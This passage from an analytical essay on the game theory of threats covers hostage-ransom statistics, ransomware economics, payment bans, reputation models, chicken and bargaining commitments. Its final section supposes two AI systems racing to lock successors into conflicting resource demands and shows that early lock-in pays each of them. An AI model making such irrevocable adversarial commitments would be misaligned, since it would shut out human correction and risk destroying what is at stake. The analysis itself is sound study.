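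A group that grows stronger may both take more hostages and win more concessions, even if neither causes the other. Geography could matter too. Jenkins notes that after 2001 al-Qaeda's kidnappers took a number of their hostages in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons.

Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They studied 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries from 1978 to 2005. Governments negotiated in about a third of these cases, and terrorists got at least part of what they demanded in 16%. The researchers combined the numbers of incidents, deaths and hostages into an index for each country and year. In their main estimate, the index rises by about 10% when a country negotiates in ten percentage points more of its cases.

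Large sieges are probably more likely to lead to negotiations, which could produce the same pattern even if negotiating did not encourage terrorism. Arin and colleagues try to remove this effect by using data from earlier years to predict how often each country negotiates. They also find that terrorism is more strongly associated with negotiating at all than with giving terrorists what they want, which is odd if concessions are the incentive. In separate monthly data for three countries, terrorism rose after negotiations in Iraq and Lebanon but fell in Colombia.

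Comparisons between nationalities give less support to deterrence. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counts 1,185 Western hostages of terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. New America finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are taken hostage. But these counts don't measure the risk to each person, which also depends on how many people from each country were in dangerous places. If three times as many Americans as Italians were in such places, an American's risk was about half an Italian's.

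The comparison can also miss deterrence because kidnappers may not choose hostages by nationality. A 2015 study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, which Jenkins cites, concludes that they often seize whoever is available. If they learn a hostage's nationality only afterwards, a French ransom also encourages them to take Americans, and an American refusal also discourages them from taking French hostages. The United States and France could then have the same kidnapping rate per person exposed, even if refusal deterred many kidnappings of both nationalities. Arin and colleagues tested whether one country's negotiations affected terrorism in others and found no effect they could distinguish from chance.

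Refusal can also move kidnappings from one kind of victim to another. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas switched to corporate executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. In Brazil, where the government gave in, the number of prisoners it released for a single diplomat rose from 15 to 70 in little more than a year. Uruguay's government refused, and kidnappings continued there too. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the governments' often brutal suppression of the groups responsible.

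Jenkins thinks the fate of the kidnappers matters more than policy on concessions. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. In the model, this corresponds to high values of f and F, which can deter an attack even if the target always pays.

### Whether refusal leads to more deaths

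Hostages from countries that refuse to pay ransoms are much less likely to survive. By New America's count, captors murdered 41 of the 225 American hostages (18%) and 35 of the 823 who were neither American nor British (about 4%). Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union outside Britain went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans.

Some of this difference is probably due to who the captors were and what they wanted. Jihadist groups at war with the United States had reasons to kill Americans whatever its policy on ransoms. According to the West Point study, jihadists murdered 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers murdered 6% of theirs. Jenkins points out that some of these other kidnappers wanted cash and got it from private parties. But hostages of a single group, ISIS, also fared differently depending on nationality. In Syria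 it released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe, but murdered three of its four Americans, and the fourth died in captivity. Differences between groups can't explain that gap, though ISIS's particular hostility to Americans could.

Refusal can also raise the death rate among hostages by driving away kidnappers who only want money, just as it drives away bluffers in the one-shot game. The number of deaths is therefore a better measure than the death rate, but using it to judge a policy requires estimating how many kidnappings would have happened under another policy.

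The two sets of figures cover somewhat different incidents, but they allow a rough calculation. Suppose that paying would have increased the number of Americans taken by 87%, the top of Brandt and colleagues' range, from 225 to about 421. If paying had also lowered the murder rate to the 4% seen among other Westerners, captors would have murdered about 18 Americans instead of 41. With 421 hostages, refusal saved lives only if captors would have murdered more than about 10% of them even with payment. The policy would then account for less than about 60% of the gap in murder rates, and hostility for the rest. That is possible, but the data are not enough to tell whether it is true.

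The calculation leaves out people who would have been killed with weapons bought with the ransoms, and there could be many of them. Uruguay's Tupamaros needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentina's guerrillas could raise that much or more from one kidnapping. But New America considers the kidnapping of Westerners a minor source of income for ISIS.

France's experience shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of refusing to pay. In 2010 France decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that. But five of the 12 were connected with rescue attempts or threatened raids, and France still paid some ransoms, including to ISIS in 2014. The deaths are therefore evidence about partial refusal combined with more frequent raids. In the one-shot model, a partial increase in refusal can lead to more threats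 being carried out than under either the old policy or full refusal.

If families, companies or other governments secretly pay for American hostages, kidnappers have more reason to take Americans than the official policy suggests, so the data understate how much a complete refusal to pay would deter kidnapping. Those payments also save some hostages, so the data understate how many would die under a complete refusal.

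### How one victim's refusal protects others

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. Criminals often send it to many organisations at once without knowing which ones will pay. A victim that refuses to pay mainly helps other organisations. Cartwright and colleagues point out that the victim is unlikely to take that benefit into account, unlike a government that is the victim every time.

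Cartwright and colleagues adapt Lapan and Sandler's game to a single victim who can spend money on protection but can't credibly threaten to refuse to pay. Attacks stop once their chance of failure exceeds C/(C + F), where C is the ransom and F is the criminal's cost of a failed attack. This is the same formula as the break-even refusal rate, with failed attacks in place of refusals. If the ransom is $1,000 and a failed attack costs the criminal $10, protection has to stop about 99% of attacks to deter them.

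Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, model a whole population of victims and concentrate on backups. In their main numerical case, there are 100 identical organisations and one attacker:

1. Each organisation chooses its backup effort, b. At the same time, the attacker chooses a ransom and its attack effort, a.
2. The attack infects each organisation with probability a/(10 + a), so each further unit of effort adds less than the one before.
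3. Each victim pays the ransom or permanently loses data worth 5/b. The more often it makes backups, the less it has to lose.

A victim pays if the ransom is no more than 5/b, so the attacker demands exactly that. Each unit of attack effort costs the attacker 10, and developing the software costs another 10. Its expected profit is

100 × [a/(10 + a)] × (5/b) − 10a − 10.

Even with the best choice of a, this is positive only if the ransom is above about 1.73, which requires b to be below about 2.89. Enough backups therefore deter the attacker without anyone promising to refuse payment, because they lower the ransom until an attack is not worthwhile.

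The organisations tend to choose less backup effort than this. Suppose each unit of backup effort, b, costs 0.75 and ordinary computer failures cost an organisation 5/b. An infection costs it 10 in lost business whether or not it pays, and it counts future losses at 90% of their value. An organisation that expects to pay if infected chooses a backup effort of 2.45. The attacker then demands 2.04 and infects 30% of organisations, and each organisation's average cost is 6.93. If they all raised their backup effort to 2.89, the attacks would stop and the average cost would fall to 3.72.

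The extra backups would cost each organisation only about 0.05. But once the attacks stop, any one organisation can save that 0.05 by cutting back, since the attacker won't return for a single victim. If they all cut back, the attacks resume. When the attacker charges the full value of the data, organisations do better to make somewhat more backups and refuse to pay. The attacker then lowers the ransom, and the organisations cut back again. With these numbers, b alternates between 2.45 and 2.79, and the attacks never stop. Laszka and colleagues find that organisations choose too few backups even when they give future losses their full weight, so procrastination isn't the only cause.

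The same numbers can be used to work out the effect of refusal, though Laszka and colleagues don't consider this extension. Suppose some organisations never pay, the attacker knows how many but not which ones, and everyone keeps b at 2.45. Sixteen refusers are enough to make the attack unprofitable, which protects all 100 organisations. A single refuser lowers everyone's chance of infection by about a third of a percentage point. This is worth about 3.8 to the 100 organisations together, of which the refuser gets about 1%, or 0.04. If an organisation's data is worth 1 more to it than the ransom, refusing costs it 0.27 on average, so it will pay, even though refusing would save the others 14 times that amount.

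Refusal by 16% of victims would not be enough to make real ransomware unprofitable. Cartwright and colleagues cite estimates that between 2% and 40% of victims paid CryptoLocker, an early strain, so at least 60% refused, yet it was still very profitable. Surveys of businesses disagree even more. Laszka and colleagues cite one in which 70% of executives at affected companies said they had paid, and another in which 96% of those affected had not. Without better estimates of how many victims pay and what attacks cost, nobody can say how much refusal would be enough.

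### Banning payments

Since refusing to pay mostly benefits others, a government might require it. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* models several firms that each decide whether to pay, where every payment encourages attacks on all of them. A tax on payments could be enough if attackers don't adjust to it. But attackers can respond by asking for less, as with the family's forfeit in Selten's game. This may make victims more willing to pay, in which case a ban may be the only remedy.

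According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the British government consulted in 2025 on banning ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, which would extend an existing ban on payments by government departments. The government confirmed in July 2025 that it would go ahead (Leiu, *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector*, 2025). *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (Goodwin, 2026), published in February, still describes the ban as a proposal, along with a scheme for preventing other payments and a duty to report attacks.

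Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time. According to Jenkins, the bans had little apparent effect, and he warns that such bans can drive negotiations underground. Families have a strong motive to pay secretly, and few prosecutors want to charge them. A public hospital would probably find it harder to hide a payment than a family would, so a ban on ransomware payments might be easier to enforce.

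A ban on ransom payments might do more damage when it fails to deter attacks. If refusing to pay causes a hospital ten times the loss that paying would, a ban lowers the hospital's total loss only if it prevents more than 90% of the attacks the hospital would otherwise suffer. Laszka and colleagues raise the same concern about penalising payments when patients or power plants are at risk. A ban could still be worthwhile for the country, because the hospital's refusal also protects others.

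Whether a payment ban on some organisations also protects the others depends on whether attackers can tell which ones it covers. Suppose an attacker divides its effort equally between two groups of 100 organisations like those in Laszka and colleagues' model, and each organisation has a 15% chance of infection. A ban then stops all payments by one group, while backups stay the same. If the attacker can't target the other group, the attack is no longer profitable, and both groups are safe. If it can, it moves all its effort to the group that still pays. That group's infection rate doubles to 30%, and the total number of infections doesn't change.

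A ban on ransom payments by public bodies is closer to the second case when attackers choose their victims individually, because they can easily tell a city council from a private company. The law firm Slaughter and May warns that private companies outside the British ban may be targeted more. The outcome would be closer to the first case if attackers send the same software to everyone.

These two outcomes also make it hard to judge a partial ban by comparing the organisations it covers with the rest. If attacks merely moved, the covered group would look 30 percentage points safer, even though the ban had prevented no attacks. If attacks stopped altogether, the comparison would show no effect. An evaluation would have to track total attacks over time, including those that victims now keep quiet, which is a good reason to introduce the reporting duty before the ban.

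## Repeated threats and a reputation for refusing

A target that expects many threats might try to make its refusals believable by refusing the first few, without relying on a law or a forfeit. Reinhard Selten, who devised the kidnapping game, showed in 1978 that this is harder to justify than it seems. His example was a chain store with branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that costs both sides money. Opening a shop corresponds to making a threat, sharing the market to conceding, and the price war to refusing a threat that the threatener then carries out.

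Suppose 20 threateners approach Bob one after another, and each can see how he treated the earlier ones. Each demands $6,000. If Bob refuses, the threatener is committed to pressing a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money and costs the threatener $6,000. Everyone knows these figures. The last threatener can be sure that Bob will pay, because paying costs him $4,000 less than refusing and no later threatener will see what he does. Bob therefore can't influence the last threatener by refusing the 19th, so he pays the 19th too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th and so on back to the first, so all 20 threaten him and he pays $120,000 in total.

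Selten called this a paradox because it seems implausible. After watching Bob refuse ten threats in a row, most people would expect him to refuse the eleventh. But Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that the argument gives threateners no reason to learn from his past refusals. However often Bob refuses, the next threatener still expects him to pay.

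The argument also depends on there being a known last threat. Milgrom and Roberts show that when the series has no end, refusing every threat can be stable if Bob cares enough about the future, because paying once would bring threats forever after. Paying every time is also stable, as are infinitely many patterns in between, so removing the last threat makes refusal possible but gives little reason to expect it.

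### A small chance that the target is a committed refuser

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, keep the known end to the series of threats but make the threateners slightly unsure about Bob. He might be a committed refuser, who would rather suffer the harm than pay, or he might be flexible, with the payoffs above. His reputation, p, is the probability threateners assign to his being a committed refuser. A single payment proves that he is flexible, so his reputation falls to zero, and every remaining threatener threatens him and gets paid. A flexible Bob therefore has a reason to refuse early threats.

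Let n be the number of threateners left, including the one now deciding, and write b for the break-even refusal rate r*, which is 1/2 here. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, the threatener stays away if

p > bⁿ

and threatens if p is lower.

The rule comes from working backwards. A flexible Bob pays the last threatener, so that threatener expects a refusal with probability p and stays away if p is above b. With two threateners left and p below b, a flexible Bob can't gain by always refusing, because a refusal would then reveal nothing about him and the last threatener would still threaten. So he refuses just often enough that a refusal raises his reputation to exactly b, where the last threatener might stay away. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the overall chance of a refusal must then be p/b. The first of the two threateners stays away if p/b is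 above b, which means p > b². Each additional threatener multiplies this threshold by b.

Suppose Bob starts with a reputation of 10%. With four threateners left, b⁴ is about 6%, below his reputation, so the fourth from last and all those before it stay away. With three left, b³ is 12.5%, above his reputation, so the 18th threatener makes the first threat, expecting a 40% chance of refusal. If Bob is flexible, he refuses one time in three. A refusal raises his reputation to 25%, which leaves the 19th threatener indifferent between threatening and staying away.

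A flexible Bob loses $18,000 on average over the whole series, instead of $120,000. But about 0.54 threats are carried out per series, averaged over both kinds of target, compared with none if Bob always pays.

Even a one-in-a-thousand reputation for refusing would keep threateners away until the last nine rounds, though that number depends heavily on b. The table shows how many rounds at the end of the series can include threats, for buttons that cost different amounts to press.

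| Approximate cost of pressing the button | Break-even refusal rate, b | Reputation 10% | Reputation 1% | Reputation 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 0.50 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| $3,000 | 0.67 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| $667 | 0.90 | 21 | 43 | 65 |
| $61 | 0.99 | 229 | 458 | 687 |

If the button costs only $667, a reputation of 10% doesn't deter even the first of Bob's 20 threateners. A small doubt about whether the target will give in is enough to deter expensive threats, but deterring cheap ones requires either a strong reputation or a very long series of threats.

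Reputation can deter threats even if every threatener knows that Bob is flexible, as long as they aren't sure what the others know. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two threateners. The first knows that the target would rather concede, but the target can't tell whether the second knows it. The target would refuse the first to keep the second in doubt, and the first can predict this, so it makes no threat.

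Kreps and Wilson are cautious about their result because they suspect that a modeller could get almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt. Game theory doesn't establish which doubts real threateners have. It seems reasonable to suspect that a government would refuse on principle, but much less reasonable to suspect this of a parent whose child is in danger.

### The break-even number of future threats

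In Kreps and Wilson's solution, nobody threatens Bob early in a long series. Milgrom and Roberts's model allows for early tests. Some threateners in it gain from making a threat even if the target is certain to refuse, so they belong to the undeterred share. Others may test the target because it might be a type that always concedes. A target that refuses when tested suffers the harm immediately, in return for fewer threats later.

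Refusing costs Bob H − D more than paying. Suppose that after a refusal nobody threatens him again, and that after a payment everyone does and he pays D each time. Refusing then lowers his total loss if the number of future threats is more than

(H − D)/D.

With the $6,000 demand, this number is 0.67, so one future threat is enough. With Alice's original demand of $1,000, it is nine. If Bob gives each threat only a fraction δ of the weight he gives the one before, even an endless series justifies refusing only if δ is above 1 − D/H, which is 0.9 for the $1,000 demand. Kreps and Wilson's model has the same limit. If δ is below it, a flexible target concedes to the first threat, however many threateners remain.

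The number of later threats Bob must deter to reduce total executed harm depends on what he would otherwise do. If he would pay every later threat and threateners spare those who pay, no number is enough, because none of those threats would have been carried out. If he would refuse a tenth of them, deterring ten prevents one executed threat on average, so he must deter more than ten to outweigh the harm he accepts now.

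These figures assume that everyone sees the refusal and responds to it. In practice some threateners may not know a target's record, as with kidnappers who haven't heard of a no-concessions policy. Let m be the share of later threateners who still threaten, because they missed the refusal or because nothing deters them. If Bob refuses them too, each potential threat costs him mH on average instead of D, and the break-even number becomes

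(H − D)/(D − mH).

With Alice's demand, the number of future threats Bob must face to recover his loss from refusing rises from nine to 18 if m is 5%, and to 45 if m is 8%. If m is 10% or more, he can't recover the loss however many threats he faces. The limit is the same as in the one-shot game, u < D/H, except that m also includes threateners who could be deterred but don't know about the refusal.

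One refusal may not convince everyone who sees it, but repeated refusals must eventually stop threats from anyone who can be deterred. Such a threatener makes a threat only if it expects a refusal with probability below its break-even rate b, so each refusal multiplies Bob's reputation by at least 1/b, and that reputation can't exceed 100%. Milgrom and Roberts calculate that if no threatener has a break-even rate above 1/4, a target that always refuses faces at most four threats when its initial reputation is about one in a thousand, and at most nine when it is about one in a million.

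A Bob with a reputation of 10% would face at most five threats from threateners like Alice. Refusing all five would cost him $50,000, so if always paying would mean paying more than 50 times, he is sure to lose less in total by always refusing.

One very large threat can change this calculation. Suppose someone demands $20,000 from Bob and threatens $200,000 of harm, while all later threats are like Alice's. Refusing costs him $180,000 more than paying, so he would need to deter more than 180 later threats to make up for it. He would probably pay, and in Kreps and Wilson's model that would destroy his reputation. They admit they made reputation easy to destroy and think this is part of what makes it powerful. Real threateners might instead treat the payment as an exception, which would preserve Bob's reputation against ordinary threats but encourage anyone who can make another very large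 one.

### When outsiders can learn what the target is really like

A flexible target builds its reputation by acting like a committed refuser, which is difficult if other evidence can expose it. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds public news about the target's true type after each encounter. For Bob, this could be a leaked email about whether he would pay. If he is flexible, the news tends to lower his reputation even while he keeps refusing.

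A refusal then deters later threats only until the news has undone its effect. Dilmé and Kolb find that for a very patient target, a long series leads to full deterrence only if a refusal deters enough later threats, on average, before the news lowers the target's reputation again. In the notation used here, that average must be at least the break-even number, (H − D)/D. If the news is more revealing than this allows, the first threatener threatens a target whose initial reputation is low enough, however long the series.

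With Alice's and Bob's payoffs, their results imply that a sufficiently patient Bob still gets full deterrence if the news from each encounter typically reduces the odds of his being committed by at most about 4%. If the threatener gives up so little by threatening that b is 0.99, the limit is only about 0.1%.

Bob might instead try to hide the evidence. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies players who can erase parts of their own record, and finds that a patient player can then show what type it is only after a delay that lowers its payoff. A target that can conceal ransom payments has a similar problem, because the few refusals others see could be all that remains of a longer record that included payments.

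Whether reputation works also depends on why some targets are committed. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, assume that the committed target chooses its plan at the start, and that threateners see the plan with a small chance of error. Reputation then fails completely, and Selten's result holds again.

To see why, suppose the committed target plans its last refusal for the 15th threatener. A flexible target copies this plan until then, so the 15th threatener has learned nothing about which kind it faces. A flexible target will pay the 15th, since all later threateners will make their threats anyway. If the initial reputation was below b, the 15th threatener therefore makes its threat. The committed target would have done better to plan to pay the 15th, and the same argument then applies to each earlier refusal in turn.

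Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out commitments to random plans. Such commitments might preserve the value of reputation here, as random choices do in the one-shot game with noisy reports. Their result still suggests that reputation is more reliable when threateners believe that some targets refuse out of conviction, or under rules the targets can't change, than when threateners know that every target who refuses chose the policy for its advantages.

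### When the threatener has a reputation too

So far each threatener has met Bob only once and has had no reputation of its own to protect. If the same threatener keeps returning, or a single dispute drags on, both sides can gain by appearing never to give in. Kreps and Wilson find that each side then keeps holding out for another round in case the other gives in. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study this as bargaining over a surplus when either side might be obstinate, meaning it will never accept less than its opening demand.

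Suppose Alice encrypts files that are worth $10,000 to Bob and nothing to her. She demands $8,000, and he will pay only $2,000, so each wants 80% of the surplus. Each has a 5% chance of being obstinate. Every day of delay reduces the value of a deal to each of them by about 10%. A player who reveals that they are flexible can do no better than accept the other's demand, so each waits for the other to concede. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

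For the waiting to continue, a flexible Bob must be indifferent between conceding now and holding out a little longer. Let α be the share a player demands, ρ its rate of impatience and λ the rate at which it concedes, with subscripts A for Alice and B for Bob. Conceding gives Bob 1 − α_A, so delay costs him ρ_B(1 − α_A) per day. If Alice concedes first, he gains an extra α_A + α_B − 1. The cost and the expected gain balance when Alice's concession rate is

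λ_A = ρ_B(1 − α_A)/(α_A + α_B − 1).

Bob's rate is the same with the subscripts exchanged. Both rates here are 0.1 × 0.2/0.6, or about 3.3% per day.

As the days pass without a concession, each player becomes more convinced that the other is obstinate. If a player's initial chance of being obstinate is z, the other becomes certain of it after −ln(z)/λ days, because a flexible player would have conceded by then. For both Alice and Bob, this takes 90 days. Typically one of them concedes after about two weeks. In one dispute in 400, both are obstinate and Bob never gets his files back.

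The delay nevertheless costs the two players at least $6,000 of the $10,000 on average, because a flexible player expects only $2,000, exactly what it would get by conceding immediately. The loss would be nearly as large if each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being obstinate, because the concession rates don't depend on that chance. Both players are probably flexible, but *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin 2006) explains that neither wants to reveal this, because doing so amounts to admitting defeat.

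Abreu and Gul show that this large loss at very low z depends on the two sides being evenly matched. Suppose Bob's impatience is 12% per day instead of 10%. Alice then has to concede faster to keep him willing to wait, so if she doesn't concede, he becomes convinced sooner that she is obstinate. For both sides to reach certainty on the same day, Bob must sometimes concede at the start. He does so 39% of the time if z is 5% for both, 68% if it is one in a thousand and 90% if it is one in a million. The delay disappears as z approaches zero, but slowly in this example. If the players can also choose among many possible demands, the outcome is close to an immediate deal in which the more patient side gets more, about 55% for Alice here.

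Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in laboratory experiments that included obstinate types. Other participants imitated these types, broadly as the model predicts.

In this model, a reputation for refusing helps Bob only if it is stronger than Alice's reputation for never lowering her demand. If the two are equally impatient, and threateners think there is a 50% chance that Bob is obstinate while the chance that Alice is obstinate stays at 5%, she gives in immediately 90% of the time, and a flexible Bob's expected gain rises from $2,000 to $7,400. If the chance that Alice is obstinate also rises to 50%, his expected gain falls back to $2,000, and the chance that he never recovers his files is 25%.

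## Chicken: two sides that commit before seeing each other's choice

In the dispute over the encrypted files, Alice and Bob could watch each other for weeks before one of them conceded. In the game of chicken, both sides choose at the same moment. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first driver's listed first:

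| First driver's choice | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| Swerve | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

Let p be the first driver's estimate of the chance that the second will swerve. Daring is worth 5p − 100(1 − p) on average, and swerving is worth −(1 − p). Daring is therefore better only if

p > 99/104,

or about 95%.

The break-even refusal rate gives the same answer. Compared with swerving, daring gains 5 if the other driver swerves (G) and loses 99 if the other driver dares (K), so r* is 5/104. A driver who is known to dare 5% of the time deters the other from daring, whereas Bob had to refuse two thirds of the time to deter Alice. Threats are easier to deter in chicken because the threatener loses far more by carrying one out than they gain if it succeeds. But deterrence only works if the other driver knows the policy before choosing.

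The game has two stable outcomes in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third, the mixed equilibrium, each dares with probability 5/104. They then crash about once in 433 games, and each loses 0.05 on average. If they tossed a coin to decide who swerves, they would do much better, each gaining 2 on average.

The mixed equilibrium requires each driver to be exactly right about the probability that the other will swerve. Suppose instead that each puts it at 97%. Each then expects 1.85 from daring and −0.03 from swerving, so both dare and both lose 100. Each calculated correctly from that estimate and knowingly accepted what looked like a 3% risk. If both had estimated 94%, both would have swerved.

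### Committing first and committing blind

Now suppose one driver can lock the steering wheel where the other can see it. The other driver then has to choose between losing 1 and losing 100, and swerves. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that bargainers can gain by limiting their own freedom to back down.

But both drivers may be able to lock the wheel. A driver who looks first and sees that the other's wheel is already locked can only swerve, so each has a reason to lock early and look afterwards. If both do this at about the same time, they crash. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarises Schelling's view that commitments made without knowing the other side's moves can lead to incompatible positions, and then to delay or no agreement.

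Being first matters even more when one side's commitment can depend on the other's. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) uses the example of Britain's letters of last resort, in which a new prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate can deter an attack if the enemy knows about it. But suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if Britain orders retaliation. The order would then cause the attack, and omitting it would leave Britain defenceless. If Britain had committed first, it could have made the same threat to the enemy.

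This is a problem for any policy of refusing threats, because a threatener who commits early enough can threaten to punish the other side for adopting the policy. Landis and Schwartzbach are concerned with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run automatically and that their creators can't change afterwards. On most blockchains anyone can read these programs, so one contract can be written to respond to another.

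### Commitments that sometimes fail

Many commitments are less reliable than a locked steering wheel. Politicians who have promised never to give way may find that voters don't mind much if they do. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first paper to formalize Schelling's argument. In its model, two players announce demands at the same time, without knowing how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns how much it would lose and decides whether to stick to its demand.

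*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) reproduces Crawford's result in a simpler version, in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole sum at stake. Let q be each player's chance of having the high cost. For any q, there is an equilibrium in which the players make incompatible demands and fail to agree with probability q², the chance that both have the high cost. If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Each player is tempted to demand more, hoping that only the other will be able to back down.

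*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models bargaining in which trying to commit has a small cost and succeeds with probability q. Suppose two players will split $10 evenly if neither is committed. Each can pay c to try to commit to demanding the full $10, and the two attempts succeed or fail independently.

Suppose the other player tries to commit. A player who stays flexible gets $5 if that attempt fails, which is worth 5(1 − q) on average. A player who also tries gets $10 if only its own attempt succeeds and $5 if both fail, which is worth

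10q(1 − q) + 5(1 − q)² − c.

Trying is therefore better by 5q(1 − q) − c. If the other player stays flexible, trying is better by 5q − c. So when c is small, each player does better by trying, whatever the other does. When both try, both attempts succeed with probability q², and the players end up in conflict.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Chance of conflict (q²) | Each player's average, before the cost of trying | Cost below which both try |
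|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | $4.69 | $0.94 |
| 50% | 25% | $3.75 | $1.25 |
| 75% | 56% | $2.19 | $0.94 |
| 90% | 81% | $0.95 | $0.45 |

If neither player could commit, each would get $5 and both would be better off. Ellingsen and Miettinen prove that when q is below 1 and the cost is low, this conflict is the only outcome left after repeatedly removing every strategy that is worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. In *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a survey of such models, Miettinen (2022) describes their key finding as that costly commitments that may fail can make waste unavoidable.

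If attempts to commit never fail, a player facing someone who is certain to commit gains nothing by committing too, so the game is more like chicken. Either one player takes everything, or both choose at random. If committing costs 10 cents in the $10 example, players who choose at random each commit 98% of the time, end up in conflict in 96% of games, and average 10 cents each. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) conclude in *Disagreement and Authority* that players in such a setting cannot reach an efficient compromise, even if they can make side payments.

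The drivers, by contrast, crash in only 0.2% of games when they choose at random. The difference comes from what a player saves by conceding. A driver loses 1 by swerving and 100 by crashing, so D/H is 1/100. A player who faces a demand for all $10 gets nothing whether they concede or refuse, so D/H is 1 and they have no reason to concede.

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates Ellingsen and Miettinen's argument that players won't avoid this by committing to a more modest demand if commitments never fail. Nobody commits to $5 or less, because staying flexible earns at least as much at no cost. With those demands ruled out, committing to $7 is always worse than committing to $10 seven times out of ten and staying flexible otherwise. Against a flexible opponent, the mixed plan averages $8.50 instead of $7. Against an opponent committed to more than $5,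 the $7 demand always ends in conflict, while the mixed plan collects what is left over three times out of ten. The mixed plan also incurs the cost of committing only seven times out of ten. The same reasoning rules out every other demand between $5 and $10.

### When a larger demand is harder to enforce

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a commitment to demand everything is as likely to succeed as a commitment to demand slightly more than half. Dutta objects that this chance should depend on the demand, because the more one side asks for, the less the other side gets by conceding and the more likely the other side is to hold out.

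Dutta lets the cost of backing down take any value in a range and assumes that both sides learn the costs, with a very small error, after making their demands. If both face the same cost, they always agree. When the demands are incompatible, either both sides stick to them or the side that demanded more backs down, so each side wants to demand less than the other. If the costs are independent and tend to be high enough, an equal split is stable and disagreement is not. But if backing down costs nothing or more than the whole sum, disagreement is possible even when both sides can see the costs.

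One of the paper's examples is the dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides made their demands, neither could be sure which the public would support. The campaign then attracted so much support that Hazare would have lost a great deal of credibility by backing down. The government had less to lose, as everyone could see from the rallies and opinion polls, so it backed down.

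Conflict may also be less common when the parties can try again. In Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, two players who fail to agree make new demands in the next round, and the penalty for backing down grows with the size of the concession. The players agree immediately if they would abandon any plan for one that is better for both. In other equilibria, they begin with extreme demands and soften them over time. Commitments can also wear off. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, find that the players then start with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment has lapsed. The deal is more equal when commitments lapse faster.

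Players who will bargain repeatedly have a further reason to think about the terms. In Pei's model, each division becomes the default for the next negotiation, so a player who accepts a bad deal starts the next one from a worse position. Pei proves that if both players are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period, but does not show that players would reach one.

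People in experiments seem to reach something similar without much difficulty. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide €12 in a version of the ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, the proposer received €2 and the responder nothing. In one treatment, only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum share. A responder who cared only about money should have demanded €10, but most asked for about half. In another treatment, both sides committed irrevocably at the same time. Both tended to commit to an even split, and in the late rounds they lost almost nothing to disagreement, while participants in the ordinary ultimatum game were still losing a significant amount to refusals.

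So being able to commit before seeing the other side's choice need not lead to conflict, at least when both sides have the same idea of a fair division. Participants in this experiment had an obvious fair division and several rounds to learn what others would do. Two parties who value different things, or who meet only once with a great deal at stake, lack these advantages.

### Commitment races

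In a commitment race, each side hurries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. Writers on conflict between AI systems worry about such races because an AI may be able to make commitments that others can check, for example by handing a negotiation to a successor with fixed instructions. Suppose two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. If checking takes time, both can lock in the demand before either learns of the other's, and the demands add up to 120%.

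To see why they might both do this, suppose the resource is worth 100 and a clash destroys it. Each AI becomes able to lock in its demand for 60 at a random time during the same 30 days, and verifying the other's commitment takes two days. An AI that finds the other already committed accepts the remaining 40. If neither ever commits, they split the resource evenly.

If both AIs lock in as soon as they can, they clash about 13% of the time, and each gets about 44 on average. An AI that never locks in gets only 40 against one that does. If the other AI never locks in, locking in brings 60 instead of 50. Each therefore does better by locking in as soon as it can, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Faster verification would reduce the clashes, to about 3% of the time if it took half a day.

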